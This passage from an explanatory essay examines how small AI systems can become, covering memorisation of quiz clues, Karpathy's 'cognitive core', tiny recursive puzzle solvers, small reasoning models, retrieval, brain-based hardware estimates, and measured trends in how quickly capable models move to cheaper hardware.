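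The model's training text might have included old clues, so Noever and McKee separately scored it on 8,950 clues broadcast after its training data ended. It answered 65% of them. This is good evidence that the model hadn't just memorised clues, but it doesn't show that the model can answer without having stored the relevant fact, because new clues usually ask about old facts. Noever and McKee also write that Watson would score zero on later clues, which can't be right, because the clues in its contest were new to it too.

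The result fits the storage measurements. If each of the 529,939 clues needed its own 50-bit record, the records would take up about 3 megabytes. Preparing for any clue a quiz writer might think of requires much more, but even at 0.7 bits per parameter, a model with 14 billion parameters can hold about 200 million such records. Watson needed its servers to search its documents and weigh the evidence with more than a hundred scoring methods within about three seconds. A language model answers without that search, just as a strong Go network can play without most of the search that earlier programs relied on.

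Quiz knowledge is also the kind that people write down most often. The small model scored 88% on science clues and 87% on places, but only 58% on wordplay, so part of its shortfall doesn't come from missing facts. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96% on a sample of 300 older clues and 95% on 300 from after the smaller model's training. With samples that small, each of these two scores could be off by two or three points, but the gap between the models is far larger.

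### How large the store would have to be

Nobody has established how much a general system has to know, and the available estimates differ by more than a hundredfold. Allen-Zhu and Li think that 7 billion parameters, properly trained, could hold everything in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks. At 8 bits per parameter, that is 7 gigabytes, which a good laptop can hold easily. The estimate assumes that about 20 billion words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or less than one bit per word. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this but have not measured it.

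At the other extreme, Li cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database of facts about people, places and things, after 100 passes through it. At 8 bits each, those parameters would take up a terabyte. The two sources contain different things. Better training might reduce the trillion considerably, because 100 passes are fewer than the 1,000 exposures that gave 2 bits per parameter.

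The number of parameters needed also depends on the job. An AI assistant for a family doctor has to know common diseases and drugs thoroughly, and perhaps a few billion parameters would be enough. A system that replaces every specialist in a large hospital also has to know rare syndromes and unusual drug interactions, and in Li's test only the largest models knew the rare facts.

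## How small the reasoning part could be

Hospital specialists don't memorize every rare syndrome. They look things up, and an AI system could do the same. If it keeps its facts on a disk or on the internet, its parameters have to hold only the ability to find facts and reason about them. The size of the system would then depend on how many parameters reasoning requires.

### The cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, calls the part that reasons a "cognitive core". In an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he wanted to take the memory out of language models, so that they keep only the methods of thinking and have to look things up. He guessed that in 20 years a model with a billion parameters could hold a productive conversation, and that it would detect when it lacked a fact and look it up. At one byte per parameter, such a model takes up a gigabyte,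 which fits on a phone.

Karpathy thinks today's models remember too much. After one or two passes over a random string of characters, a model can sometimes recite the whole string, which no person can do. He suspects that this recall distracts models from general patterns, which people have to look for because their memories are poor. He also blames the training text for the size of today's models. A typical internet page is junk, and compressing so much of it takes a very large network, so most of the network's capacity goes to memory. He would use a capable model to cut the text down to the parts that teach thinking, and then probably distil a small model from a larger one.

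His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, thought a billion parameters might be far too many and suggested tens of millions or fewer. Karpathy gave no calculation but felt that anything interesting should take at least a billion. He would also leave some basic knowledge in the core, because a model that looks up everything can't think in its head. A billion parameters would leave room for that knowledge. If a quarter of them stored facts at 2 bits per parameter, they could hold 10 million of the 50-bit records in the earlier example.

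Developers have built much smaller reasoners than this for puzzles, and somewhat larger ones for mathematics and code.

### A puzzle solver with seven million parameters

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which has two layers and about 7 million parameters. Its best-known test is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

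The network works with the question x, its current answer y and a scratchpad z, all stored as lists of numbers. In the standard setting it goes through these steps:

1. It updates z six times, each time using x, y and the previous z.
2. It updates y once, using z and the previous y.
3. It goes through steps 1 and 2 three times, which makes 21 passes through the network.
4. It repeats all of this for 16 rounds, starting each round from the y and z of the one before.

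That adds up to 336 passes through the same two layers. During training, the network gets a correction after every round, so it learns to improve whatever answer it has.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model, its predecessor | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
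| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not published | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion, by Jolicoeur-Martineau's figure | 66.7% | 16.0% |

Training for ARC-AGI took about three days on four data-centre GPUs. The work won first prize for papers in a contest based on these puzzles, according to the contest's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

The comparison favors the small network, which trained only on ARC-style puzzles, while the language models in the table are general systems. No version of the network can write a sentence. A separate version, trained on 1,000 very hard sudokus and 1,000 shuffled copies of each, solved 87.4% of a set of similar sudokus. The same design solved no mazes, and the version that solved 85.3% of the mazes solved only 74.7% of the sudokus. Doubling the number of layers in the sudoku version lowered its score to 79.5%, probably because there was too little training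 data for a bigger network.

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) analysed a public copy of the model. The model makes 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, for example by swapping colours or rotating the grids, solves each one and takes a vote. It scored 40% with the vote and 29.25% with a single attempt. The later recursion steps added little, raising the score from 38.25% after the first step to 40.5% at the end.

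A third test gives the strongest evidence against the idea that a general reasoner could be tiny. Along with the grids, the network receives an identifier for the puzzle, which is a list of numbers learned in training. When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced the identifier with a blank or random one, the score fell to zero. Jolicoeur-Martineau writes that every altered version of every puzzle has its own list of 512 numbers. For the 400 puzzles in this test, that makes up to 205 million stored numbers, nearly 30 times the network's 7 million parameters. The small network therefore relies on a large lookup table, and probably needs further training before it can attempt a puzzle that isn't in the table.

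The network takes up only 14 megabytes of memory, but it does a lot of arithmetic. A grid has up to 900 cells, so one pass takes roughly 7 million × 2 × 900, or 1.3 × 10^10 FLOP. With 336 passes and 1,000 votes, one puzzle takes about 4 × 10^15 FLOP. A language model with 17 billion active parameters would do about as much arithmetic to write 120,000 tokens.

Later work has improved the design without making it more general. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) merged the answer and the scratchpad into one set of numbers, some changing quickly and others slowly. With the same number of parameters and the same compute, the merged design scored 3.8 points higher on the sudokus. It also beat the published ARC-AGI scores by 5.4 points on the first set and 0.5 on the second. Most of the successors they survey were also tested on puzzles.

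### Small language models for mathematics and code

Language models of a few billion parameters are closer to what Karpathy has in mind. In November 2025 the Chinese company Sina Weibo released VibeThinker-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. According to *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025), it scored 74.4 on the AIME 2025 mathematics exam. Kimi K2, which has about 1.1 trillion parameters but doesn't reason at length before answering, scored 49.5. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, VibeThinker scored 46.7 and Kimi K2 scored 75.1.

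Its successor has 3 billion parameters. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, started from an existing model for code and trained it further in four stages:

1. Strong "teacher" models wrote several solutions to each problem in mathematics, code and science. The team discarded wrong ones and trained the small model on the rest, ending with the hardest and longest.
2. The model then practised with verifiable rewards. Training gave most weight to problems that it solved about half the time, which are also the ones where a pass or fail carries the most information.
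3. The team collected the best solutions from the practice stage and trained the model on those it still found surprising.
4. A last round of practice taught it to follow users' instructions.

The table gives the resulting scores. They come from the developers, who took the figures for other models from published reports and leaderboards.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | OJBench (harder programming) | GPQA Diamond |
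|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 80.2 | 38.6 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 62.0 | 23.5 | 76.2 |
| GPT-OSS | 120 billion | 93.2 | 81.9 | 41.5 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 80.8 | 48.4 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 85.0 | 54.7 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not published | 91.7 | 87.4 | 58.8 | 91.9 |

On competition mathematics, the 3-billion-parameter model matches models more than 200 times its size. It also succeeded in 123 of 128 attempts at recent contest problems on the programming site LeetCode, a higher share than Claude Opus 4.6 managed. The test had only 32 different problems, though, with four attempts at each.

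Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning with checkable answers compresses into a compact core that a model can reuse, while knowledge needs parameters in proportion to the number of facts and unusual cases it covers. They call this the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis, and they don't claim that a 3-billion-parameter model can replace a large general one.

The mathematics scores are good evidence for the first half of the hypothesis, but the evidence for the second half is weaker because GPQA Diamond tests reasoning as well as knowledge. The small model's score rose from 46.7 to 70.2 in seven months while its size only doubled, and Qwen3.5-4B beats it by six points with one billion more parameters. In Li's analysis of published results, GPQA scores also rose quickly at a fixed model size, while scores on obscure facts did not. A test of rare facts would test the second half better,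 but Xu and colleagues' benchmarks don't include one.

The small model scores 20 points below Gemini 3 Pro on OJBench, even though that benchmark's answers are as easy to check as any. This result complicates the first half of the claim. Harder programming may need more knowledge of algorithms, or the compact core may have limits of its own.

The model is untested or weak outside its training focus. In *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, Raschka notes that, by the developers' own description, they didn't train it to use tools or to work as a programming agent. A cognitive core would need those skills to search for what it doesn't know. He also advises keeping the higher scores in the report separate. The AIME score of 97.1, for instance, comes from having the model make 32 attempts at each problem and then check five key claims in each attempt. The report also omits the total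 GPU hours, so outsiders can't tell what the training cost.

VibeThinker-3B has knowledge as well as reasoning skill, because its base model had already learned from a large body of text and code. Its teachers were much larger models, so its success shows that a small network can hold a great deal of mathematical skill once larger systems exist to teach it. Distillation in game programs also required a stronger player to learn from.

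### How retrieval works

Retrieval means looking information up in an outside store while working. In a common arrangement, a developer prepares the store in advance and the model draws on it for each question:

1. The developer splits the documents into passages of a few hundred words.
2. A small network turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar lists. An index stores the lists.
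3. When a question arrives, the same network turns it into a list of numbers, and the index returns the passages with the closest lists. Many systems also match exact words, which works better for names.
4. The system places these passages in front of the question, and the language model answers with both in view.
5. An agent can read the results, decide that something is missing, and search again.

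Storing text on disk takes hardly any expensive memory. If the billion documents in Watson's collection averaged 4 kilobytes, they would fill a 4-terabyte disk. If a search returns ten passages of 500 tokens each, a 3-billion-parameter model needs about 3 × 10^13 FLOP to read them, which would take a gaming card about 0.4 seconds at full speed.

Retrieval can help small models most with rare facts, which they know least about. By Li's fitted line, a model with 3 billion parameters answers about 32% of his rare-fact questions from memory, and one with 700 billion answers about 69%. To catch up, the small model would have to find and correctly read the answers to just over half of the questions it can't answer from memory. This seems achievable, because most of those answers are on some web page. The Qwen team's search agent, which practised in invented worlds, also became much better at searching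 without any added parameters.

Some things are harder to look up. A search starts from a question, and much of an expert's knowledge is knowing which question to ask. A doctor who knows that tiredness and sore joints can come from an iron disorder will notice if the patient's skin is oddly bronzed. A small system without that knowledge will search for tiredness and sore joints and find many causes that are more common. The system also has to detect when it lacks a fact, because otherwise nothing prompts it to search. Google's small Gemma models rarely detected this on Li's hardest questions.

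The system then has to judge what it finds. Two pages may give different doses of the same drug, one because it is out of date and the other because it is about children. Working out why they differ takes background knowledge, and looking that up leads to more pages that need judging. A bad passage can even mislead a model about a well-known fact it would have got right unaided.

Retrieval also gets less reliable as a task draws on more facts. If a system finds each fact it needs 95% of the time, it finds all 20 facts behind a complicated decision only 36% of the time, assuming the misses are independent. Some discoveries come from connecting two facts that nobody thought to look up together. A person can make such a connection while thinking about something else, but a search engine returns only what resembles the question.

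Other abilities never get written down in a form that a reader can use. Someone can read a whole Hungarian grammar and still be unable to follow a conversation in Hungarian. Knowing when a negotiation is about to collapse, or when a paragraph needs cutting, is similar in some ways. People write about these skills, but a reader acquires them through practice, and a model has to store the result of that practice in its parameters.

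### Whether reasoning can do without knowledge

Sean Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, argues for separating a model's reasoning from its knowledge. A model looking for the most important email in an inbox shouldn't have to multiply through the parameters that store the order of the kings of England. If an email does mention a king, a short summary from a search uses far fewer resources than keeping that knowledge in the network.

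But he doubts that a strong reasoner with almost no general knowledge is possible. People learn a technique from concrete examples and can apply it generally only after using it many times. If a model's ability to reason is built on examples like these, removing the examples may remove the ability. Reasoning itself may also need a lot of parameters. He cites research by Anthropic in which a question about dogs activated only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a larger one also had recognisable patterns for "animal" and "pet". Good reasoning may need such broad concepts, and a small network may not have room for them.

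TheZvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, is also sceptical. He writes that if he were equally clever but knew far less, he would in effect be rather dumb, and he gives young people as an example. He rejects Karpathy's claim that knowledge gets in the way of thinking.

Contest mathematics requires a few hundred theorems and a lot of practice in combining them, and a model with 3 billion parameters is evidently large enough for that. But medicine, law and engineering rely on a much larger body of ordinary knowledge, which experts use without noticing. A reasoning core for these fields would have to contain that knowledge, with only the rare details stored elsewhere. It would probably need many more than a billion parameters, though nobody has measured how many.

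### What fits on which machine

Karpathy would keep facts out of the model's parameters, whereas a mixture of experts stores them there and uses only some of its parameters for each token. Extra knowledge therefore requires much more memory but little more arithmetic in a mixture of experts.

For one person using a model alone, even the active parameters strain the memory more than the processor. The processor has to fetch every active parameter from memory for every token it writes, so

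tokens per second ≤ memory speed / size of the active parameters

Karpathy explains in a 2023 note, quoted by Willison in *13 items tagged “andrejkarpathy”*, that a processor handling a single stream of text is almost idle while it waits for parameters to arrive from memory. He compares an A100, a data-centre chip that reads 1,935 gigabytes a second, with a MacBook M2 laptop that reads 100. The laptop's memory is 19 times slower, but its quoted arithmetic speed is about 180 times lower, though the two arithmetic figures may count operations of different precision. For a single user, the laptop is therefore slower by much less than its arithmetic speed would suggest.

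The table applies the formula at one byte per parameter. The assumed graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 1,000 gigabytes a second, the speed of the Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming card. The assumed workstation has 512 gigabytes of ordinary memory and reads it at 200 gigabytes a second. The disk delivers 3 gigabytes a second, Goedecke's figure for moving parameters on a phone. The last two rows use the sizes of the Qwen team's larger simulator and DeepSeek-V3-Base.

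| Model | Stored | Read for each token | 32 GB card | Workstation | From disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 3 GB | 3 GB | 333 tokens a second | 67 a second | 1 a second |
| 25 billion (enough for a billion records) | 25 GB | 25 GB | 40 a second | 8 a second | One in 8 seconds |
| 70 billion | 70 GB | 70 GB | Doesn't fit | 3 a second | One in 23 seconds |
| 397 billion, 17 billion active | 397 GB | 17 GB | Doesn't fit | 12 a second | One in 6 seconds |
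| 671 billion, 37 billion active | 671 GB | 37 GB | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | One in 12 seconds |

Real programs run slower than these upper limits. A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before it answers. That takes the smallest model half a minute on the card and the 397-billion-parameter model 14 minutes on the workstation. The largest model, reading from the disk, would need about 34 hours.

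On the workstation, the 397-billion-parameter model generates text four times as fast as the 70-billion one, although it is almost six times as large, because it reads only 17 gigabytes for each token. Arithmetic hardly limits its speed. Each token takes 3.4 × 10^10 FLOP, so a gaming card's processor could handle about 2,400 tokens a second, but the card's memory could supply parameters for only 59 tokens a second, even if all the parameters fitted on the card.

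A data centre avoids most of this limit by serving many people at once. It uses each parameter it reads from memory for a hundred conversations. A home user with one conversation can't do that, so a large mixture of experts will usually be cheaper to rent than to run at home, even when the hardware to run it exists.

Retrieval is faster than running a model's parameters from a disk because it reads far less data. The largest model reads 37 gigabytes for every token it writes, whereas a search reads an index and a few pages for a whole question. Ordinary, inexpensive hardware is therefore enough to store facts that a system can keep as text, but skills, background knowledge and the sense of what to look for have to be in fast memory.

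### What the human brain suggests

The human brain is the only general system known to run on small hardware, so several people have tried to estimate what computing hardware would match it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, did so in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (January 2023). He asked what it would take to run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, three years after the method for building one became widely known. He gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run it at human speed, and an 85% chance that a 2033 gaming PC could run it at a fifth of human speed or better.

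For arithmetic, Byrnes started from a report by Joe Carlsmith on the brain's computing power. One of Carlsmith's methods counts the signals that pass through synapses, the connections between nerve cells:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals a second = 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second

Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal, which gives a range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second. An RTX 4090 performs up to 8.3 × 10^13, so the range runs from an eighth of one card to about 1,200 cards.

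Byrnes argued for the lower end. He thought 10^14 synapses was the better count and one FLOP per signal was enough. He also expected a program to do the brain's work without copying its nerve cells, just as a laptop multiplies two numbers far faster than it can simulate the circuits of a pocket calculator. He guessed that this saves a factor of about 100, but did not justify the figure. He settled on 10^14 FLOP a second as a very conservative upper limit. The median forecast on the site Metaculus at the time was far higher, at 3 × 10^17 FLOP a second for AI on a par with people.

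For memory, Byrnes guessed that about a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, stores the kind of knowledge a language model has, such as vocabulary and celebrity gossip. He put this at 10^10 bits by comparison with GPT-3, so the whole cortex would hold about 10^11 bits, or 10 gigabytes. That is only a thousandth of a bit for each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses. A graphics card could read 10 gigabytes a hundred times a second. He also argued that most memories stay inactive until something cues them, which is why people sometimes need a reminder before they see a connection. If so, a program with the brain's abilities could keep most of its knowledge in slower memory.

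In June 2024 Byrnes added two corrections. First, he raised his limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The text alone might take 3 gigabytes. Second, he accepted that he had confused useful information with the capacity to store it. A brain may need far more capacity than it fills, for example to keep track of a huge number of unlikely ideas in case evidence builds up for one of them. He thought this might explain why developers get better results by training a large network and distilling it than by training a small one. He left his probabilities unchanged because he had already allowed for errors of this size. But 100 gigabytes wouldn't fit on the 4090, so the program would have to keep dormant knowledge in the PC's slower memory.

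A commenter objected to Byrnes's arithmetic. At any moment most of the brain's connections are silent, and the brain does almost no work on them. A graphics card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies full tables of numbers, so it would have to process the silent connections too. The commenter estimated that this raises the requirement from 10^14 to 10^17 FLOP a second. A program that skips the silent connections would instead have to fetch scattered numbers from memory, at about one byte per FLOP. That is 10^14 bytes a second, and a card can read only 10^12, so the program would need about 100 cards. The commenter added that Byrnes couldn't assume low memory use and low computation together, because compact ways of storing information usually take more computation to use.

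Byrnes replied that the brain doesn't seem to get more thinking out of each operation than language models do. By his estimate, the brain's language areas use about 3 × 10^12 FLOP in the third of a second it takes to have a thought, and GPT-3 needed a tenth as much for something comparable. The commenter put the two much closer together and pointed out that the brain learns language from perhaps a hundredth as much text. Another commenter, an engineer who works on chips for running neural networks, estimated 68 terabytes of memory at one byte per connection. By his figures, memory was a much bigger obstacle than arithmetic.

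Much of this disagreement is about whether a program has to imitate the brain's wiring. The engineer's 68 terabytes and the commenter's 100 cards apply to a program that does. Language models already handle grammar and conversation without imitating it, which favours Byrnes for language at least. But another commenter noted that Byrnes, in estimating memory, had assumed what he needed to prove, that a 2022 language model stores everything a person needs for human-level language.

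Estimates of what people remember come out smaller still. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer used experiments on how much people retain of what they read and see to estimate that an adult's memory holds about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. At 2 bits per parameter, a network would need half a billion parameters to store that. A more generous calculation assumes that a person keeps 10 bits for every waking second. With 16 waking hours a day for 30 years,

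10 × 57,600 × 365 × 30 ≈ 6.3 × 10^9 bits

or about 0.8 gigabytes, which would need some 3 billion parameters. Both results are close to Karpathy's guess, and a phone could hold either network.

The weak point is the number of bits kept per second. The nerves from the eyes carry about 10 million bits a second. If a person retained one bit in a thousand of that, the total would be around 800 gigabytes, and the network would need 3 trillion parameters. Byrnes's partial answer is that programs for recognising speech and images already work at least decently and, he believes, compress to less than a gigabyte each. Most of what the eyes send probably tunes a few general skills and leaves no separate memory.

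Part of a brain's structure also comes from evolution rather than experience. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, so it can hold at most 0.8 gigabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain. Inheritance therefore can't add much to the amount of information a brain holds, but it may save a great deal of learning. Natural selection tested variations of the genome over hundreds of millions of years, and the developers of a small general program would have to find an equally good starting point with their own compute.

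## How quickly language models have moved to smaller machines

Language models have been in wide use for about four years, long enough for several groups to measure how fast their hardware needs fall. These measurements are a more direct test of the analogy with games than a list of differences between games and general AI. On exam-style tests, models that run on home computers have trailed the best models of any size by no more than about a year. They have lagged further on other abilities and have hardly improved at recalling rare facts.

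### Models that fit on one graphics card

In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the frontier with the best models that fit on one gaming graphics card. A card has to hold more than the parameters:

memory needed = parameters + stored keys and values + overhead

Epoch's researchers assumed that parameters are rounded to 4 bits, which in practice takes about 0.54 bytes per parameter. They allowed about 7 gigabytes for the keys and values of 8,000 tokens and 2 gigabytes for overhead. That leaves room for about 27 billion parameters on a 24-gigabyte Nvidia RTX 4090 and about 40 billion on its 32-gigabyte successor, the RTX 5090. They fitted one line to the record scores of models within these limits and another to the record scores of frontier models, and measured the average distance between the lines in months.

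| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A mixture of tests, including the next two | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Hard questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | People's votes between anonymous answers | 12.4 months |

In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond. In July 2025, EXAONE 4.0, a model with 32 billion parameters from the Korean company LG, scored 74%.

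Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer than benchmarks suggest. In one odd case from its data, Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, with 4 billion parameters, scored 61% on GPQA Diamond in August 2025, about what Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored ten months earlier. On MMLU-Pro it scored 52%, close to the 50% that Claude 2.1 had scored 21 months earlier. Tuning or a lack of knowledge in some of the subjects could explain the difference. The longer lag on LM Arena also fits the warning, although small models were gaining about 125 Elo points a year there and frontier models only 80.

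The allowance of 8,000 tokens favors small models. The best ones in mid-2025 were reasoning models, which Epoch notes can average 20,000 tokens per answer. At that length, uncompressed keys and values would fill about 16 gigabytes, leaving room on the RTX 5090 for about 25 billion parameters instead of 40 billion. However, the lag would have been slightly shorter if the researchers had included models that keep some of their parameters in the computer's slower memory.

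Distillation is one reason the lag is so short. Before 2025, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters scored at most 47% on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, DeepSeek distilled its large reasoning model R1 into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, raising the smaller model's score to 62%. Its MMLU-Pro score rose only from 70% to 74%.

Epoch's comparison ends in August 2025, and its later data allow only a rough update. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. In Epoch's 2026 table, a Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, which Alibaba released in February 2026 and which is small enough for an RTX 5090, has an ECI of 144.9. That falls between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at 142.0 and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, at 147.3. By these scores, the lag was still ten to twelve months. But this estimate rests on a single model,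 and that model's uncertainty range of 141 to 151 also includes GPT-5's score. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, so the lag could be as short as six months.

### Open-weight models that need a server

People often quote a shorter lag, of about four months, for open-weight models in general. This figure measures how soon anyone can download a model of a given ability, but that model may be too large for a home computer. The investor Tunguz says Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 0.54 bytes each, the parameters alone would need 1.5 terabytes of memory, which is 48 RTX 5090 cards' worth.

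The four-month figure comes from Epoch AI. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model's score had to be strictly higher. An earlier analysis had found a three-month gap for January 2023 to October 2025, so the gap had not closed. Epoch says the true gap may be larger because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and because leading companies don't always release their best models.

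In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best models in hacking ability. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

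AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. On average, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months.

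CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6. It rated the model's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months. The next Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, did not narrow the gap. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* places it six to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking.

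### The Densing Law

A lag in months doesn't show how much smaller the later model is. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure that with what they call capability density:

density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score / parameters the model has

If a model with 7 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 14 billion, its density is 2. The calculation has four steps:

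1. The researchers trained small reference models, with 5 million to 830 million parameters, on different amounts of text. They fitted a formula, L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β), for how the error L on test answers falls with the number of parameters N and training tokens D.
2. They used larger, well-trained models to fit an S-shaped curve that converts this error into a test score.
3. For each of 29 open-weight models, they worked backwards from its score to the number of parameters a reference model would need, assuming that the reference model had trained on a trillion tokens.
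4. They divided by the model's actual size and fitted a line through the logarithm of the highest density reached by each date.

The scores came from five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Meta's Llama 1 had a density below 0.1 in February 2023, and the best models of 2024 reached about 3. The natural logarithm of the record density rose by 0.0073 a day, so the record doubled about every 95 days (ln 2 / 0.0073). The same paper also gives a doubling time of 3.3 months, and later work usually cites 3.5. At these rates, the number of parameters needed for a fixed score falls 11- to 14-fold a year.

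About four months after Mistral-7B appeared, MiniCPM-1 matched its performance with 2.4 billion parameters, 35% as many. The law predicts 40% for that interval.

The trend probably overstates how much model designs have improved. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, and Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the gain in density to more and better training text. A developer who trains a small model for longer spends more on training but reduces the hardware needed to run it. Game developers made the same trade-off when they trained longer to search less. According to Epoch AI, training text per active parameter in open-weight models has roughly tripled each year since 2022.

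The researchers also concede that some developers tune models to the tests. They have an interest in the result, too, since Tsinghua University, where several of them work, credits the team with the MiniCPM models, one of which is among the two densest in the paper. However, they found that only one of the pruned or distilled models they examined was denser than the larger model it was made from.

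The law also fails for rare facts. Li found that models of a fixed size improve at recalling them only about a tenth as fast as the law predicts.

### Yearly gains in language models and in games

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of compute needed to reach a given level of performance with the methods available at the time. For language models, some estimates of its improvement are about threefold a year and others about sixfold, with wide uncertainty. For developers catching up to a level others have already reached, estimates range from 16- to 60-fold a year.

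Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Low estimates usually come from comparing how much compute different models, each trained from scratch, need to predict text equally well. A developer who is catching up has advantages that this comparison leaves out. The pioneer has shown that the method works, stronger models can write training examples, and a small team can concentrate on the abilities that the tests measure.

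Comparing single models can exaggerate the gain. In Epoch AI's data, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 has an ECI of 142.2 and used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, has almost the same score and used an estimated 3.3 × 10^25. An eightfold reduction every three months would compound to several thousandfold over a year, which is implausible. The gap between these two models mostly reflects differences in how the companies train.

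For regulators, though, an unusually efficient developer matters as much as the average one. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148.2, slightly above o3. Its training used an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25.

The table lists several measurements alongside the game figures. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) collected those on image recognition and GPT-3 in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*.

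| What fell | Period | Total fall | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions searched per second, Deep Blue to Pocket Fritz | 1997–2009 | 10,000-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Compute that Stockfish needed for its 2021 strength | 2013–2021 | 32-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Compute to train a strong Go program | 2017–2019 | About 40-fold | 6-fold |
| Compute to train a strong Stratego program | 2022–2025 | About 500-fold | 8-fold |
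| Compute to train an image classifier to the level of AlexNet, a 2012 network | 2012–2019 | 44-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy | 2017–2021 | 200-fold | 3.8-fold |
| Cost of training a language model to GPT-3's level, by one company's claim | 2020–2022 | 10-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Parameters for a fixed score on five tests | 2023–2024 | Halved every 95 days | 14-fold |

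Language models have moved to smaller machines at least as fast as chess programs did. Deep Blue's 10,000-fold reduction is about 13 halvings, which took chess 12 years. At the rate of the Densing Law, 13 halvings would take about three and a half years, if the law held for that long and for every ability.

Go and Stratego are fairer comparisons with language models than chess is, because their figures also cover the first few years after a breakthrough. In those years, developers cut the compute needed to train game programs six- to eightfold a year, well within the range of estimates for language models. Early versions of any program tend to be inefficient, but chess programs had been improving for decades by 1997, so the easy savings were already gone.

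Xiao and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 2.1 years. Combining this with the growth in density, they calculate that the effective size of the largest model that fits on a chip of a fixed price doubles every 88 days. Better chips account for only about a ninth of that growth, compared with between a third and a half of the improvement in chess. Progress that depends so heavily on better training could slow quickly if money or ideas ran out, whereas chips improved at a fairly steady rate for decades.

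### The cost of a finished task

Prices can also be used to track compute migration, because a company that needs less hardware to answer a question can charge less. Xiao and colleagues report that a million tokens from GPT-3.5 cost $20 in December 2022. By August 2024 a better model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, cost $0.075, or 267 times less. Prices fell faster than density grew, which they credit to better software for serving models. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the drop varied a lot between tasks.

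A person with a job to do pays for the finished work, though, and not for tokens:

cost per finished task = price per token × tokens per attempt / success rate

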